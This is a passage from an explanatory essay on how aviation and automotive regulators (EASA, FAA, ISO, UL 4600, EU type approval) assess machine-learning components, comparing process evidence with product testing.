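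During training, engineers record the architecture, settings, software and results so that an auditor can reconstruct how they produced each version of the network. EASA does not ask applicants to show that the training software is reliable unless they want to use its reliability as evidence. It prefers them to rely on checks of the frozen network.

The engineers then verify the trained network on separate test data. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA expects tests against the requirements, evidence that the network is stable and robust across the whole ODD, and "quantifiable generalization bounds". Such bounds are hard to supply from theory alone, so applicants can combine theory with tests on new images. EASA (2026) lists its own research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which looked for practical ways to assess generalisation, robustness and the completeness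 of data.

The second V starts when engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which may store each weight in fewer bits. This conversion can change even the small stripe detector's answer. The detector's last layer multiplies three values by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. Stored as four-bit numbers, with 0.40 as the largest, the first two become about 0.057 and 0.114. For the picture with rows 3.2 3.2 6.8 6.8 2, the score rises from −0.08 to 0.02, and the answer switches from "no stripe" to "stripe". The new answer happens to be correct, but it differs from that of the network the engineers verified. EASA therefore asks applicants to document every such conversion and show that it has not made the network worse. After that, the usual standards for software, hardware and whole systems apply.

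### What replaces traceability

Training a network breaks part of DO-178C's chain from requirements to code, and learning assurance replaces that part. Engineers trace the system's operating conditions to the operational design domain (ODD), the ODD to the data, and the data to a particular version of the network. They then test that version against its requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability.

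These links help engineers investigate a failure. If the detector misses a wet runway at dusk, an engineer can look up how many such images it trained on and who labelled them. The links are less useful for finding unintended functions in advance, because even a complete record of the training images doesn't show whether the network has learned to rely on the grass beside the runway.

EASA also requires explainability, which means giving people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the system produces its results. What counts as relevant depends on the audience. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail to find the cause of an error, while a pilot needs to know, at the right moment, whether to trust the guidance on the display. The landing aid meets the pilot's need by showing the runway corners on the display, without explaining the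 network's weights.

The technical side is harder. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps as a possible technique, but heat maps can look convincing even when a network is wrong. They add that EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where engineers cannot fully understand the network. EASA lists "limits to human comprehension" among the challenges for applicants to handle, so it does not treat opacity as a reason to refuse approval. The FAA similarly wants people to be able to understand an AI system's decisions or to oversee them.

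The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude both the landing network and the collision avoidance networks that engineers can check at every entry of a table.

### Criticality and autonomy

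EASA adjusts its demands according to the criticality level, from DAL A to E, and an AI level that depends on how much authority people hand over to the system.

| AI level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Improves what the user perceives | Make every decision |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Make every decision |
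| 2A | Takes actions to help the user reach a goal | Oversee it and can override it |
| 2B | Works with the user towards a shared goal | Oversee it and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Step in when it alerts them |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Play no part in the operation |

A system's level does not determine how critical it is. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot can still be highly critical if the pilot has no time to question the advice, while a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs may be less critical. Every applicant has to analyse the system's use, safety, security and ethics in full, but the depth of the remaining work increases with both the system's level and its criticality.

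Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned component at Level A or B, the two most critical software levels, and will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples. EASA also will not lower a network's required level because the network is part of a larger system. These limits do not necessarily exclude the landing aid, even though its worst failure is hazardous, because the rules for light aircraft assign a lower software level to a failure of a given severity than the rules for airliners do.

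EASA's latest draft guidance would allow a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall to qualify for a criticality level one step lower, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The idea has some merit, because a safety assessment that counts only failures ignores the accidents a system prevents. But the benefit depends on the network working well, which the applicant still has to establish. Under the draft, the applicant could first collect real-world evidence by running the system in "shadow operations".

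### European rules at the end of 2026

None of this is binding law yet. EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which covers AI Levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. Its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. The group that helped draft it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

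Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. On 3 June, it released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts). It took comments on that issue until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

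The industry standard that should supply the missing methods is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish ED-324/ARP6983 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists the supporting information and worked use cases as expected only in June 2027. The first edition will cover Levels C and D. The committee writing the standard, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A or B.

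Applicants do not have to wait for all this, because EASA can attach special conditions to an individual project. Predictions about the first approval have been optimistic. Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reported that EASA's framework would allow one in 2025. His *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that the first use would probably be to warn that an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection. Andrew Mitchell, who heads training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

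The Council of the EU gives the original starting dates for most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The approval of aircraft, cars and trains remains under existing transport law, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules there. NPA 2025-07 is the first step in doing this for aviation.

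### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started from individual projects instead of a general framework. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing rules where they work and to begin with functions of low criticality. Where the rules do not fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a method for that project and record it in an issue paper. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will begin with learned systems. On 28 September 2026, FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies.

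Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser was the test case. The FAA approved an issue paper for it that applies to several categories of equipment. The requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only one part of a larger program. The network has an unusual advantage because it replaces a conventional algorithm that takes more computing power. Engineers can run that algorithm to check the network's answer for any input, much as they can consult the ACAS Xu table. The case shows that the FAA can agree on evidence for a learned function, but it helps little with networks that process camera images, because they have no such algorithm to compare against.

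In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed what it wants applicants to measure, including how closely the finished network's output matches the data, the error expected in use and the statistical confidence in that estimate, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA also wants to know how the network behaves inside and outside its ODD. It calls behaviour outside the ODD "unintended", a narrower meaning than the term has in DO-178C. If the stripe detector mistakes a dark stripe for a bright one within its ODD, the mistake counts towards the error rate, and nobody has to investigate what the network has learned instead.

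With camera images, researchers have got as far as Level C, using a system that reads runway signs. Dmitriev and colleagues first built a network to the requirements of Level D. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they raised the system to Level C by running two different networks side by side. Aviation rules allow a function to reach a higher level than its parts if the parts are independent. Christensen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that conventional methods can reach Level C for some learned functions, and say that higher levels need new methods. But the work is a case study, not an approval, and its argument depends on the two networks not making the same mistakes, although image networks often do.

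At the highest levels, the most complete argument is the safety case for ACAS Xu described by Christensen and colleagues. It covers a network combined with a safety net, and uses a diagram to link each claim to its evidence. Neither the safety net nor the argument applies to cameras.

### Standards for cars

Car engineers have kept ISO 26262 for faults and added other standards for what it leaves out. The first, ISO 21448 (2022), deals with the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera cannot tell a white truck from a bright sky.

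Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Before the first crash, the white truck was an unknown hazard. Once engineers know about it, they can improve the network, add a radar or keep the car off roads where the hazard can arise, and then test whether the change worked. They also search for other unknown hazards through simulation and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

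I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, that roughly estimates how often new kinds of hazardous situation will appear. It divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the hours driven. If 10,000 hours of driving produced 20 such kinds, a new kind should appear about once every 500 hours. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, and it does not measure how dangerous the new situations will be.

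ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a process for the AI components themselves. (A PAS is a specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) The process covers safety requirements for the network, requirements for the data, analysis of possible errors, testing, and monitoring after release, so it has much in common with learning assurance. Developers have to combine the results into an argument that the component is safe enough.

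UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies the same idea to a whole autonomous vehicle. The maker must write a safety case. Suppose its main claim is that a robotaxi will rarely injure pedestrians within its ODD. The argument might divide this into claims that the detector sees people early enough, that the car leaves room for them, and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. For the detector, the evidence could be its miss rate on test images, an audit of the labels, and the results of road trials.

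A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, for example by asking how many people in the test images used wheelchairs. The standard lists many such topics for the maker to consider, but it sets no maximum miss rate and prescribes no method of testing. The maker also has to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the car is in use. If the safety case claims that a robotaxi stays out of closed lanes, each entry into one is evidence against that claim. Rushby's complaint that aviation standards leave their reasons unwritten does not apply here, because the safety case states its reasons. But a maker writing its own argument may be inclined to look for evidence that supports it.

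### How driverless cars reach the road

These standards are mostly voluntary, and legal permission is a separate matter. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve a car before it goes on sale, but can investigate it afterwards and order a recall. Federal standards mostly set tests for particular equipment, such as brakes and lights. One adopted in 2024 requires automatic braking for pedestrians, which testers check with dummies on a track. A network can pass such a test without anyone examining how it works or how it responds to people who look very different from the dummy.

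States decide who may operate cars without a driver. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. For public use, the manufacturer describes the ODD and certifies that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The state can later suspend or revoke a permit. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information. Under this system, much of the evidence about a network comes from driving on public roads, as it has with Waymo.

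In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before manufacturers can sell it. In December 2021, Germany approved a Mercedes system that drives by itself on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, with a driver ready to take over. EU rules for fully automated vehicles followed in 2022. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and safety concept, checks its tests and simulations, and has some tests repeated on a track or road. Manufacturers must also report on safety after the vehicles enter service.

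The EU rules suggest a target of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation. The death rate for American drivers is nearly three times as high. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that a system meets the target would take 30 million hours without a death. The rules initially limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year, and a fleet of that size running ten hours a day would need about five and a half years to accumulate those hours. European authorities therefore cannot confirm that the target has been met before they grant approval. Like aviation authorities, they infer that the system will meet it from the manufacturer's work and a limited number of tests.

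### Process evidence and product evidence

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it focuses on how developers build a network rather than on the network installed in the aircraft. A team could document its data, training and reviews perfectly and still produce a bad network. If the ODD for the stripe detector never mentioned dark stripes, the detector could misread every dark stripe even though all the records were in order. An engineer in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* similarly argues for judging a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

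Defenders of process evidence can reply that authorities already infer the failure rate of Level A software from compliance with DO-178C, so rejecting the same kind of inference for neural networks would be inconsistent.

The comparison between learning assurance and conventional software assurance is weak for two reasons. First, conventional software has decades of service behind it, which gives authorities some basis for thinking that the process works. Learning assurance has no such history. Second, much of DO-178C consists of inspecting the product itself. Reviewers compare code with requirements, and any mistake they find is in the software that will fly. Reviewers of training data can see what the network was trained on, but they can find out what it learned only by testing it.

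Product tests, however, also depend on process. A score of 99.9% means little if the test images were also in the training set, or if the team trained 20 networks and submitted the one that happened to score best. An assessor cannot detect either problem from the finished network and its score, but can from a reliable record of development. The FAA's list also depends on process, because expected error and completeness of data are only as reliable as the data behind them.

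The dispute matters more at higher criticality levels. At Level C, a large test fleet could provide evidence within months that a system meets the allowed failure rate, so an authority can ask for a sound process and then check the result. Limiting ED-324 to Levels C and D therefore makes sense statistically, although EASA attributes its own ceiling to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. The testing would take decades at Level B and millennia at Level A, so an authority would have to trust the process almost entirely. No fleet has yet flown long enough with learned components to show whether that trust is justified.
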